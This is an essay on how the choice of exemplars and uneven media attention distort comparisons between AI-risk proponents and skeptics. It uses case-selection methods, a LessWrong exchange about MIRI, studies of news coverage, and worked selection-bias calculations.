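If an exemplar's conduct is typical of her group, her record supports a guess about how an unexamined member behaves. It is a much worse guide to whether the group's view is defensible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A typical skeptic among such experts might therefore have read little about the subject and argue about it carelessly. Her record would be useful for learning about skeptics of this kind, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how a well-read skeptic argues.

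A spanning set corresponds to what Seawright and Gerring call diverse cases. The researcher divides the population into categories and takes at least one case from each, or takes a high case, a low case and perhaps a middle one on some scale. Seawright and Gerring thought this probably had a stronger claim to be representative than any other small sample, including a typical case. For skeptics, an observer could pick a machine learning professor, an AI ethics scholar and an investor. If all three misrepresent their opponents, she has some reason to think the fault is widespread among skeptics. If only the investor does, she has learned that skeptics vary, and she might look at more investors.

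A set with one member from each subgroup doesn't show how common a trait is in the whole camp. Suppose a camp has 80 academics, all careful, and 20 company founders, all careless. A set with one of each suggests that half the camp is careless, when the true figure is 20%. Seawright and Gerring acknowledged this distortion, and added that a researcher should avoid choosing an atypical member of a subgroup. So an investor famous for his insults would be a bad choice to represent investors.

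### Extreme and deviant members

Seawright and Gerring measured how extreme a country is by how many standard deviations it is from the average. On a democracy scale from −10 to +10, the average score in their data was 2.76 and the standard deviation was 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia both scored −10, which put them 1.84 standard deviations below the average (12.76/6.92), further from it than any other country.

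A person who is extreme on one scale can be typical on another. Roman Yampolskiy's 99% estimate of the risk puts him near the extreme among proponents, but an observer can't infer from it how accurately he quotes people. Someone who took his estimate as typical would also be surprised by Nora Belrose's much lower one. Seawright and Gerring thought extreme cases were safe to study as long as the researcher also considers the rest of the population. This takes some effort when the cases are people, because observers tend to remember whatever sets a group apart.

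An exemplar whose conduct was extreme would support a stronger inference about the rest of the group. If the most careless skeptic always corrected her errors, the other skeptics presumably would too. But an observer would have to examine the others to know that she was the most careless, and then he would not need the inference.

A deviant case does not fit a general expectation. Singapore is deviant because it was much less democratic than one would predict from its wealth, whereas Saudi Arabia is extreme because of its score alone. Dario Amodei is deviant if one expects people who profit from AI to play down its dangers. Studying him might show what is wrong with that expectation or which factors it leaves out. He would be a poor guide to executives who behave as expected.

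### Influential members

Seawright and Gerring use "influential" in a statistical sense, for a case that would noticeably alter the result of an analysis if it were changed or removed. In their own analysis, Nepal was by far the most influential country. They advised researchers to examine such a case to see whether it belongs in the sample, and noted that it is usually unrepresentative, since a typical case would not change the result much.

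An observer can check whether one person's score decides the comparison. Suppose Ruth scores five proponents' conduct out of 10 and gets 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2, while her skeptics average 7. The proponents average 6.4, which is worse than the skeptics, but without the last proponent they average 7.5, which is better. Before she announces a result, Ruth should make sure that his score is right and that he belongs on the list, since he may have had no effect on what other proponents believe.

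When an exemplar influences what others believe, his errors matter because people who rely on him may inherit them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is about how far to rely on one man, so it rightly examines his own record, although its author later wanted to qualify or drop one of the examples. Concluding that a camp reasons as its most influential member does also requires evidence that the others copied his reasoning. Someone can come to believe that AI is dangerous from reading an essay, and then defend that belief with better arguments than the essay had.

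### The strongest exponent

Neither Seawright and Gerring's list nor Gerring's longer list of nine techniques includes an equivalent of the strongest exponent of a view, presumably because their cases are things like countries, which do not argue for a position.

Someone who wants to know whether skeptics are right should read the best skeptic, however unusual he is. One careful skeptic is also enough to refute the claim that no careful person doubts the risk. Seawright and Gerring likewise accepted that a single deviant case can disprove a rule that admits no exceptions. But the strongest exponent of a view is a bad guide to the ordinary people who hold it, and an observer who cannot follow the arguments may not be able to tell which exponent is strongest.

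The best exponent may also be harder to find on one side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications develop the skeptics' position rigorously and systematically, though it names a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. It therefore collects skeptics' arguments from popular media, organizes them, and evaluates them. An observer who looked only in academic journals might find several strong proponents and almost no skeptics. If she then used a skeptic's newspaper column to fill the gap, she would be comparing it with work that had footnotes and peer review, and the column would probably look less careful no matter who wrote it.

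Someone who wants to judge the arguments can avoid this problem by reconstructing them. That does not help in judging conduct, because a reconstructed argument does not come from any one skeptic whose corrections or quotations an observer could check.

### An exchange about MIRI

The 2023 post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* suggested that OpenAI should stake its reputation on a testable claim about its ability to control AI. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI, and the discussion under it soon turned to whether AI risk proponents reason well.

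The critic was 1a3orn, a pseudonymous commenter who liked some of the research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) but was pessimistic about the way much of the field reasons. The opponent was a proponent who forecast AI progress and thought his side had a good record. He was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, since he mentioned a scenario he had written two years earlier, which fits Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021).

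1a3orn complained that proponents had mostly failed to make surprising predictions that could test their theories. Kokotajlo answered with a list of predictions made about a decade earlier, including that artificial general intelligence would arrive within our lifetimes, that it would act as an agent rather than a tool, and that companies would race to build it. Another commenter pointed out that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made several of these predictions in the 1990s. Kokotajlo agreed that the two deserved credit, and he took his own name off the list of people who had made the predictions because he had only talked about them privately.

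1a3orn then made the charge more precise, saying that a lot of alignment work had bad epistemics, including "the genealogically first, most influential, and most doomy" work. The central example was MIRI, which, as far as 1a3orn could tell, put the chance of doom above 99% based on a deep insight into intelligence but made no unusual predictions about anything sooner. 1a3orn argued that an insight that good should produce other confident predictions. Kokotajlo replied that "on average" the doomers reason better than the non-doomers, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky reasons better than most non-doomers.

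1a3orn's and Kokotajlo's claims use different senses of representation. By calling MIRI the most influential and the most pessimistic, 1a3orn treated it as an influential and an extreme exemplar. People often become influential by coming first, but coming first is not a sixth sense of representation. A third commenter gave a reason to doubt that MIRI is also typical, as the phrase "central example" might suggest. Most people who want to treat AI as dangerous, the commenter wrote, claim nothing like a 90% chance of disaster. They tend to claim at least 5%, or that nobody really knows. Kokotajlo's claim was about averages, so evidence about typical members would bear on it much more directly than evidence about MIRI.

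Both claims could therefore be true. Suppose each camp has 100 members, and a fair judge scores everyone's conduct out of 10 and counts anything below 5 as poor. Thirty proponents, including everyone at MIRI, score 4, and the other 70 score 7. Sixty skeptics score 3, and the other 40 score 8. Proponents then average 6.1 and skeptics 5.0, and Yudkowsky's 4 is higher than most skeptics' scores. But a lot of proponents still reason badly, including the most influential ones.

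The claims also concern slightly different groups. 1a3orn was talking about a field of research, and Kokotajlo about people with a certain belief. Belrose belongs to the field, but hardly anyone would call her a doomer.

1a3orn and Kokotajlo did disagree about MIRI. 1a3orn thought a prediction of doom needs support from other successful predictions, just as people would want to know where in the sky to look for an asteroid before they moved into bunkers. Kokotajlo thought this standard applies to both sides. If two groups expect the same things in the short term, neither has made a prediction that could prove the other wrong, and neither can hold that against the other. They disagreed about what good conduct requires, and no choice of exemplars would settle that.

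Neither commenter offered a sample. 1a3orn admitted not having read all the alignment research, and mainly cited one organization to support the phrase "a lot". Kokotajlo named some proponents with good forecasts but didn't say which skeptics he was comparing them with, and comparing averages requires a list from each camp. Each may have read widely enough to be right, but checking Kokotajlo's claim would require conduct scores for members of both camps, and checking 1a3orn's would require evidence that other researchers had learned their habits from MIRI.

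### The argument from followership

There is an argument that would make such evidence unnecessary. It holds that prominent people represent their camp because the rest of the camp picked them:

1. A camp's prominent members are prominent because other members chose to follow them.
2. People choose to follow those whose reasoning they approve of.
3. People who approve of a way of reasoning mostly reason that way themselves.
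4. So the conduct of the prominent members shows how the rest of the camp reasons.

If the premises were true, fame would work a bit like an election, and an observer could look at the people the members had chosen instead of the thousands of obscure members. The first premise is the easiest to check, because an observer can often find out how someone became well known.

Many people in this dispute became well known through their jobs. Journalists quote Sam Altman because he runs OpenAI, and they would quote his successor if he left. Amodei's employees chose to work for him, but probably partly for the salaries and interesting problems, and proponents who want to shut down frontier development never chose him. People who oppose a slowdown didn't elect Mark Zuckerberg to speak for them either. The LessWrong post about OpenAI has a similar example involving companies. Its author expected the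 public and politicians to see OpenAI as representative of AI companies in general, though Google and Microsoft had no say in this, and suggested that the idea would apply equally well to any company whose name your parents or grandparents know.

Journalists and broadcasters make some people prominent. Jacob Coxon became well known through news coverage of his warning, though proponents may have started following him afterwards. *Why They Disagree* studied guests whom Lex Fridman had invited onto his podcast, and describes them as "leading proponents and critics of AI".

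Opponents can also make someone prominent, and then the argument may lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose proponents keep sharing misquotations by Ruth's columnist because they are outrageous and easy to refute. The columnist's readership grows, and Ruth hears of her, though many skeptics have never read her. Because proponents made her famous for her bad conduct, her prominence is a reason to think her conduct is worse than the average skeptic's.

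MIRI is a more favorable case for the argument, since many proponents did choose to read it and some changed their minds as a result. Kokotajlo wrote in the 2023 exchange that he had become involved about ten years earlier, after reading and being convinced by LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, so this is direct evidence of influence. But in 2021 Kokotajlo published a detailed scenario of the years up to 2026, and he complained that most stories about the future start from an ending and work backwards. 1a3orn accused MIRI of avoiding forecasts like these, which events can contradict. If the accusation was fair, Kokotajlo adopted the belief but not the habit of avoiding such forecasts, contrary to the third premise. He is only one follower, and others may have copied more.

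The second premise is also doubtful. People follow writers who are funny, who wrote about the subject early, or who say what their readers already believe, and they may put up with sloppy arguments for those reasons. If followers stay after learning that a writer keeps misquoting people, that is some evidence about the followers' standards, but weaker evidence that they misquote people themselves.

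Even a following that meets all the premises may be a small share of the camp. If a camp has 1,000 members and 150 of them follow its most popular writer, 85% of the camp does not follow her.

The argument probably also works less well for skeptics than for proponents. Kokotajlo implied in the exchange that skeptics are a "dispersed, disunified gaggle" who poke holes in other people's arguments. If this unkind description is roughly right, skeptics have no counterpart to MIRI, and famous skeptics are mostly famous for reasons other than having a following among skeptics. Comparing MIRI with Yann LeCun would then mean comparing an organization that many proponents learned from with a man whom many skeptics merely agree with.

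## How visibility selects the people and statements that get judged

Ruth found her careless skeptics on television. If producers prefer guests who pick fights, the skeptics she never saw were probably better behaved than the ones she saw, and checking quotations more carefully would not have revealed this. The size of her error depends on how strongly people's conduct correlates with their chance of being noticed.

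### How uneven attention shifts an average

Suppose an observer notices each member of a camp with some probability p, which can differ from member to member, and each member has a conduct score X out of 10. Let E stand for an average over the whole camp. If the camp has N members, the observer notices N × E[p] of them on average, and their scores add up to N × E[pX] on average. If many such observers pooled their notes, the mean score of the people they had noticed would be

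E[pX] / E[p].

The covariance of p and X, written Cov(p, X), is E[pX] − E[p] × E[X]. It is negative when members with worse conduct are likelier to attract notice, and positive when members with better conduct are. Substituting it in gives

mean score among the noticed = E[X] + Cov(p, X) / E[p].

E[X] is the camp's true mean, so the selection bias is Cov(p, X) / E[p].

If a camp has 10 combative members who score 3 and 90 careful members who score 7, its mean score is 6.6. An observer with a 50% chance of noticing each combative member and a 5% chance of noticing each careful one will notice, on average, 5 combative members and 4.5 careful ones. Their mean score is (5 × 3 + 4.5 × 7) / 9.5, or about 4.9. In the formula, E[p] is 0.095 and the covariance is −0.162, so the bias is about −1.7 points. If she were equally likely to notice every member, the covariance would be zero and she would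 arrive at 6.6.

Selection bias distorts a comparison of two camps only when it differs between them. If television favors rude guests equally on both sides, both camps may look 1.7 points worse than they are, but the gap between them will still be right. The bias differed in Ruth's comparison because she met proponents through their academic work.

The bias can also be written as r × s × v, where r is the correlation between conduct and the probability of being noticed (p), s is the standard deviation of the conduct scores, and v is the standard deviation of p divided by its mean. In the example, r is −1, s is 1.2 and v is about 1.42. No real camp would have a correlation of −1, but v can be much larger than 1.42 if a few people get nearly all the attention, and then even a weak correlation produces a noticeable bias.

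### Whether attention goes to worse conduct

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared pundits' fame with their accuracy in the research behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* reports that he studied 82,361 predictions by 284 pundits, most of them American. Doctorates, policy experience, access to classified information and political views made no difference to accuracy, but the more media attention a pundit got, the worse their predictions were.

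An article from Marquette University Law School partly blames the people who book television guests, because they tended to call experts who made strong, coherent points. Tetlock made a similar point in Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, advising, presumably with some irony, that an expert who wants a lot of media attention should be strident and claim to know more than she does.

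Style of reasoning, rather than fame, may explain the bad predictions. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, summarizes Tetlock's book as finding that accuracy differed along one dimension, which Tetlock called the fox-hedgehog continuum. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it aggressively everywhere, while foxes know many small things. Fame and bad predictions would go together if a hedgehog's style brings her invitations and also makes her wrong more often. An observer who can see how someone argues would then learn little more from knowing that she is famous.

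How much of this carries over to AI depends on which part of epistemic conduct we judge. Tetlock's work is a decent reason to expect a negative covariance between visibility and honesty about uncertainty, because experts who claim to know more than they do will get more airtime. It is much weaker evidence about whether famous people misquote their opponents or refuse to correct mistakes.

Producers who want confident guests on AI can also find them on both sides. A program that invited only Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, whose estimates of AI risk are near opposite extremes, would leave out everyone with an estimate in between. It might make both camps look overconfident, but the comparison between them could still be roughly accurate.

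People who post more on social media are more visible there. TechSpot reports that Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argued in a 2024 paper that social media work like a funhouse mirror, amplifying extreme voices and muting moderate ones. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) uses the same phrase to describe the finding that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online.

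If the most active tenth of users write exactly 90% of posts, an active user posts on average 81 times as much as an ordinary one. Suppose the active users have an average conduct score of 5 and everyone else averages 7. The average across all users is 6.8, but someone who picks posts at random and scores whoever wrote them will get an average of 5.2. If the active users also averaged 7, this method would give the right answer. The 90% figure is evidence that v is large, but by itself it does not show whether r is negative.

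Data from Reddit seem to show that the accounts that behave badly are also the ones readers meet most often. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) draws on a study in which 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. (The Americans surveyed for the paper guessed about 41%.) The toxic accounts had also produced a third of everything on the platform. The paper's figures work out to about 580 comments per toxic account and about 37 for each of the others.

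But a single toxic comment was enough to make an account count as toxic, and someone who comments 580 times has many more chances to write one than someone who comments 37 times. Suppose every comment had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being toxic. About 5.6% of accounts with 580 comments would then count as toxic, compared with about 0.4% of accounts with 37. The busy accounts would look about fifteen times worse even though their comments were no more likely to be toxic. Some of the busy accounts surely were nastier, but the share of accounts with at least one toxic comment can't show how much nastier.

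### When expertise earns attention

Attention can also favor people who know more. The best data on this come from the dispute over climate change. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists. It counted how many of about 100,000 English-language media articles from 2000 to 2016 featured anyone from each group. It then repeated the count for 30 mainstream outlets, and again for the 224 contrarians who had published research on the subject and the 224 most-cited scientists.

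| People counted | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians 49% ahead |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians 1% ahead |
| 224 in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians 5% ahead |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists 38% ahead |

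Petersen and colleagues give 1% for the comparison of 224 with 224 across all outlets, but their counts imply about 5%. Much of the contrarians' lead came from people without research publications who appeared outside the mainstream press. People who read blogs would therefore get a different idea of who speaks on each side than people who read major newspapers, however much they read.

The 49% figure exaggerates how far the media favored contrarians, because Petersen and colleagues chose the two groups differently. They took the contrarians from the speakers at a series of conferences, a contrarian report's lead authors, and the people profiled by DeSmog, a project that documents climate disinformation. People often get on such lists because they already speak in public. The scientists qualified because other researchers cited them, which can happen to someone who has never talked to a reporter.

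Petersen and colleagues acknowledge two other problems. There are far fewer contrarians than climate scientists, so journalists looking for balance may keep returning to the same ones. The count also treats an article that dismisses a contrarian the same as one that relies on him.

The selection bias in judging a camp depends on which of its members get attention, and the same counts give a rough idea of this. The 224 most-cited scientists were 58% of their group but appeared in 91% of the articles that featured anyone from it. The 224 published contrarians were also 58% of their group but appeared in only 64% of the articles that featured contrarians. The 91% and 64% are not strictly comparable, because having one publication is a far lower bar than being among the most cited. Still, attention seems to have followed expertise fairly closely among the scientists and only loosely among the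 contrarians.

If experts are also more careful, this kind of attention makes a camp look better than it is. Suppose a second camp has 10 distinguished scholars who score 9 and 90 ordinary members who score 5. An observer has a 50% chance of noticing each scholar and a 5% chance of noticing each ordinary member. The camp's mean is 5.4, but the people she notices average about 7.1. In the earlier camp, whose combative members attracted the attention, the true mean was 6.6 but the people she noticed averaged 4.9, so she would rank the two camps in the wrong order.

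Expertise has brought people attention in AI too. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, studied Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021 and found Yoshua Bengio's name nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a few politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. One journalist asked the researchers who could be better to talk about AI "than the one who is actually making it?"

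Dandurand and colleagues did not think this was a good way to choose sources. They pointed out that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading computer scientists had a stake in AI's success and advocated its development in interviews with reporters. Social scientists hardly appeared, and the most-cited critic of AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. A great researcher can have a conflict of interest and can also describe other people's views carelessly. So attention may have a positive covariance with expertise and almost none with conduct. Academic training probably improves a person's habits with evidence, but citation counts are a poor measure of those habits.

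### Whom reporters quote about AI

Among leading AI academics, expertise did not determine who got the most coverage. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The ten most-mentioned academics on each list received 76.9% of the mentions in the British case and 70% in the American one, while more than half of the people on each list had none. The researchers found no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions.

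This is consistent with the Canadian evidence because everyone on the two lists was a leading researcher. Expertise may put someone among the people reporters consider calling without determining whom they call. Links to industry seemed to matter much more. The 16% of academics with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. Companies' large press offices may have won these academics the coverage, but companies may also have hired people who were already famous.

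Reporters also had practical reasons to keep using the same people. Finding a new source takes time, and that person may not say anything quotable. Some reporters told the Reuters Institute that they reused quotations from other outlets' articles, so one chance interview could lead to further appearances and make a researcher famous.

In the American figures, if the ten most-mentioned academics had shared their 70% of mentions equally, and the other 140 had shared the remaining 30% equally, v would have been about 2.5. The real figure must have been higher, since mentions varied within both groups. At v = 2.5, with conduct scores as spread out as in the first example, a correlation of only −0.2 between attention and conduct would give a bias of about −0.6 points. That is enough to reverse the order of two camps half a point apart if only the camp with better conduct has this bias.

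More recent coverage of language models looks less concentrated. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied 905 articles in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. They counted 1,247 appearances by people quoted on language models. Musk appeared most often, with 33, followed by Sam Altman with 32, and together they made up only about 5% of the total. Only 17% of the people quoted appeared in more than one article, although by a rough calculation they accounted for around 43% of appearances. A German reader would have encountered hundreds of people but had few chances to see how any one of them responded to criticism.

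The German newspapers also drew about equally on business and science, which supplied 30.1% and 29.8% of the people quoted. By contrast, Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people the *New York Times* quoted in articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The study also found that the paper typically presented experts from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they were claiming. An observer who drew her list of skeptics from such articles could include academics who only doubted a company's claims about a product, and who may have had no view about extinction or may even have feared it.

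*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American newspapers were generally cautious about AI, but more positive in tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for 'Echoes of influence'*, describe using a language model to extract the organizations mentioned in news articles. Counting organizations can show which interests get into the news, but not which individuals spoke for them.

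These studies sort speakers by employer, expertise or organization, not by their beliefs about catastrophe, and they do not score conduct. They therefore cannot show whether the covariance is positive or negative in either camp. They do suggest that people who rely on newspapers will hear a lot from people who work for AI companies. Several heads of those companies are proponents, so these readers may judge proponents largely by how chief executives talk.

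People can also pay for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an effort to spread content about AI's dangers that included an eight-week fellowship for experienced online creators. The fellows included former climate activists and a recent convert from BookTok, TikTok's community for readers. During the fellowship, they had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe. A viewer who discovers AI risk through one of the fellows is seeing someone chosen partly for skill at making videos. That person may also reason carefully, but that skill is an odd basis for choosing an example of how proponents reason. Opponents of restrictions on AI also have money, through political action committees backed by Silicon Valley.

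Alarming coverage does not by itself show that reporters chose extreme people, because the claim that AI could kill everyone is alarming even when a careful and typical proponent makes it. For Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic of AI alarm asked journalists why the panic over AI had been so much more extreme than the earlier one over social media. One journalist, Hutson, answered that people do not see most transformative technologies as existential risks.

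### Selection among one person's statements

Observers usually see only a fraction of what a person has said, and the formula applies to statements as well as people. Suppose a skeptic makes 1,000 public statements, of which 20 contain a serious lapse. If readers share a lapse ten times as often as an ordinary statement, lapses will make up about 17% of what circulates, although they are only 2% of what she said. An observer who chose a typical skeptic could therefore still get a badly distorted impression of her.

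Short clips can distort a person's views as well as her conduct. Improve the News' *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?* combines a scale from low to high risk with short quotations from famous people. It quotes Bengio as saying that current AI is "not anywhere close" to posing an existential threat. Someone can believe this and still be very worried about future AI, as Bengio is. It also quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as more concerned about "the risks that are here and now" than about existential threats, but the comparison is in square brackets, which show that an editor worded it. Anyone judging how Li treats the other side should look for her original remark.

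A clip may also leave out the part of an interview that counts in the speaker's favor. A ten-second video of LeCun calling Dario Amodei "completely deluded" would be authentic but would omit the reasons he gave.

Old statements can crowd out recent ones. A search of Canadian newspapers for Bengio would turn up hundreds of mentions from before 2022. In those years, according to Dandurand and colleagues, he was advocating AI's development and deployment. By 2023 he was warning that AI could destabilize democracy, and he had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. The number of old articles reflects how often reporters called him then, not how well the articles represent him today.

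Old predictions have also had more time to fail. Events have repeatedly tested the predictions of someone who has been forecasting AI progress since 2010, whereas someone who began last year may look better only because the dates she predicted for haven't arrived. An observer in 2026 knows how things turned out, so she has to ask whether a failed prediction was unreasonable when the person made it. If it was reasonable, what matters is whether the person later admitted the mistake.

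Admirers and critics pick different predictions to remember. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the experts who had made the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions, although foxes had the better averages. Suppose a hedgehog makes 40 bold predictions about AI and 2 come true. Her admirers can circulate the 2, her critics can circulate the silliest of the other 38, and both will be quoting her accurately. Judging her accuracy requires all 40, or at least a selection that does not depend on how they turned out.

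Posts and papers give different impressions of the same author. Co-authors and reviewers may catch a misquotation before a paper comes out, while a post written in the middle of a quarrel usually goes straight to readers. Both are part of the author's conduct. An observer deciding whether to trust a researcher's claims in a journal should look mainly at her papers, and one who follows her online should look mainly at her posts. But his comparison will be biased if he judges the proponents he admires by their papers and the skeptics he dislikes by their posts.

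### Records of unequal length

Even an observer who reads everything that two people have said cannot compare them by counting lapses. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of committing a serious lapse, such as misquoting an opponent, in each public statement, and that one lapse does not make another more likely. The probability of at least one lapse in n statements is

1 − 0.99^n.

If each statement independently has a 1% chance of being embarrassing, the chance of making at least one embarrassing statement is 39% over 50 statements and 99% over 500. A prolific forum writer will therefore almost certainly have said something embarrassing, while an equally careful executive who rarely speaks probably will not have.

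Counting lapses can even make the more careless person look better. If the forum writer makes 500 statements with a lapse rate of 1%, and the executive makes 50 with a rate of 3%, the writer will have 5 lapses on average and the executive 1.5, although the executive is three times as careless. The executive also has a 22% chance of having no lapses at all.

Dividing lapses by statements is better, but the two records are still not fully comparable, because some statements offer more chances to go wrong than others. Forum writers spend much of their time describing and disputing what other people think, while executives often talk about their products. Suppose a forum writer and an executive each get 1 in 100 descriptions of an opponent's view seriously wrong. The writer gives 300 such descriptions in her 500 statements and can expect 3 lapses, or 0.6% of her statements. The executive gives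 5 in his 50 and can expect 0.05 lapses, or 0.1%. The writer's rate is six times higher even though both are equally careful. A fairer rate would divide misdescriptions by descriptions.

An executive may also have staff who make his statements more reliable by checking them in advance. But a speech that a communications team has revised is a poor guide to how he handles evidence himself. A long unscripted interview would be better, and so would a written reply to a critic if he drafted it alone.

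Critics don't search every record equally hard. Suppose two people have each committed 5 lapses in 500 statements. Hostile readers have gone through the first person's archive and found 4 of them, but only 1 of the second person's lapses has been found. An observer who relies on published criticism will think the first person is four times as careless. Famous people attract more of this scrutiny, so a larger share of their lapses can be known.

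The definition of a lapse also matters, especially when the test is whether someone has ever committed one. Lee and colleagues found that 3.1% of the Reddit accounts in their data had posted a comment that, by an automated estimate, nine out of ten people would find severely toxic. When they lowered the threshold to five out of ten people, the figure rose to 33.1%. An observer who treats every unfair paraphrase as a serious lapse will find one in nearly every long record.

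A long record also contains more chances to behave well, such as the one Daniel Kokotajlo took when he corrected himself in the forum exchange about MIRI. Someone who only gives speeches rarely has such a chance to correct himself in front of his critics. An observer who counts the forum writer's mistakes should also count his corrections, and shouldn't assume that an executive with no recorded corrections made no mistakes.

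## When criticizing a weak or extreme exponent is fair

Ruth's columnist does misquote people, so Ruth can fairly publish a list of the misquotations. The list isn't a straw man, even if a skeptic calls it one, because the columnist wrote every word on it. Ruth could still be unfair in the conclusions she draws from the list or the people she applies them to.

### Straw, weak, hollow and iron men

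In the textbook straw man, a critic distorts an opponent's argument and then refutes the distortion. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) calls this the representation form and distinguishes it from the selection form, in which the critic picks a weak opponent. She may report that opponent accurately, but she misrepresents how strong the opposition is in general. *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) calls the selection form the weak man and lists a third form, the hollow man, in which the critic invents an opponent. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) describes the opposite of a straw man, the iron man, which is an improved version of what somebody said.

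All the examples in this table are invented.

| Form | What happens | With a proponent | With a skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | A critic distorts an opponent's claim | She says AI might escape control, and a critic mocks her for thinking chatbots are evil | He says extinction is unlikely, and a critic mocks him for thinking AI is harmless |
| Weak man | A critic treats a poor opponent as typical or best | A critic answers only a campaigner who has set a date for doomsday, and concludes that proponents are cranks | A critic answers only an investor who says we can unplug it, and concludes that skeptics haven't thought about it |
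| Hollow man | A critic makes up a silly opponent | "Some people want to ban computers" | "Some people would let us all die for a higher share price" |
| Iron man | A defender improves a poor claim | A campaigner says AI will kill everyone by 2030, and a defender says she only means the risk deserves attention | An investor says AI can't hurt anyone, and a defender says he only means that institutions will adapt |

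None of these is always unfair. Aikin and Casey's conference paper *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives the example of a music teacher who exaggerates, telling a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat, so that she will notice her intonation. Logic textbooks contain many bad arguments that no one in particular has made, which is fine when students are practising spotting fallacies. Aikin and Casey think the first three forms become fallacies when a critic uses them to end a discussion too early and to make the other side look incompetent.

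A novice can often catch a straw man by looking up what the opponent said. This doesn't expose a weak man, because the quotation is accurate. As Aikin and Casey point out, people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know what an accurate representation would be, and for a weak man that means knowing what the rest of the camp says.

### What the choice of an opponent implies

People in a discussion normally expect each other to say the most relevant thing they can. If a proponent answers only one skeptic, her readers will therefore tend to assume that she knew of no stronger skeptic who needed an answer. They can come away with a false belief about skeptics even if everything she wrote is true.

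She can prevent this by saying that better skeptics exist, preferably naming one. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Brad says he has heard quite a few arguments against gay marriage. Angelina replies with a particularly bad one, from a blogger who thought gay marriage would let him marry his turtle. Both know there are other arguments, and Angelina draws no conclusion about those, so Aikin and Casey see no fallacy. They add that clearing away a bad argument that many people believe can help a discussion.

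Readers may assume that the chosen skeptic is the best one available or a typical one. Pointing to a single better skeptic refutes the first assumption, but refuting the second requires some idea of how many skeptics argue the same way.

On the second kind of fairness, the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2015), imagines a critic who attacks a viewpoint for a foolish position that none, some, many or most of its adherents hold. If none hold it, the critic has attacked a straw man. Otherwise, Caplan thinks the criticism is unfair only if the critic claims that the position is more common than it is. Suppose 30 of 200 skeptics argue that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. A proponent could fairly say that "some skeptics" argue this, but not that "most skeptics" do. If 130 of them argued it, "most" would be fair too, even if the other 70 disliked it.

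This is a good test for claims about a camp, but it is harder to apply than it looks, because the critic has to count how many people make an argument and somebody has to decide whether it is foolish. Caplan's example of a foolish argument from people who share his conclusions was that the drug war has failed because there are still drugs. At least two readers replied that this argument was perfectly reasonable. Another reader objected that even if most adherents of a philosophy believe stupid things, refuting those things does not refute the philosophy. That is correct, but Caplan's test only concerns how common a foolish argument is.

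Nutpicking is weak-manning with material from places like comment threads. The name comes from a contest that the blogger Kevin Drum held in 2006. In Washington Monthly's *Nutpicking*, he called the practice lazy and self-refuting. He reasoned that if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence that liberals are crazy, there can't be many crazy liberals.

Drum's two complaints don't fit together very well. Finding only anonymous commenters is some evidence that the problem is rare if the critic searched hard, but very little if he was lazy, and a lazy critic may still happen to be right about the camp. Either way, a few comments are not enough reason to believe him, whether he found them under a proponent's post or a skeptic's.

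### The readings for a philosophy course

In 2023 a philosophy instructor posted a syllabus on LessWrong, titled *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department*, and invited feedback. One commenter, who expected to side with the instructor against critics at least 80% of the time, noticed that nearly all the required reading came from a perspective close to LessWrong's. The commenter wrote that students should be able to tell which claims were uncontroversial facts, which the instructor was merely confident of, and which were best guesses. Someone suggested adding articles and tweets by Yann LeCun and a *Nature* article against worrying about an AI doomsday.

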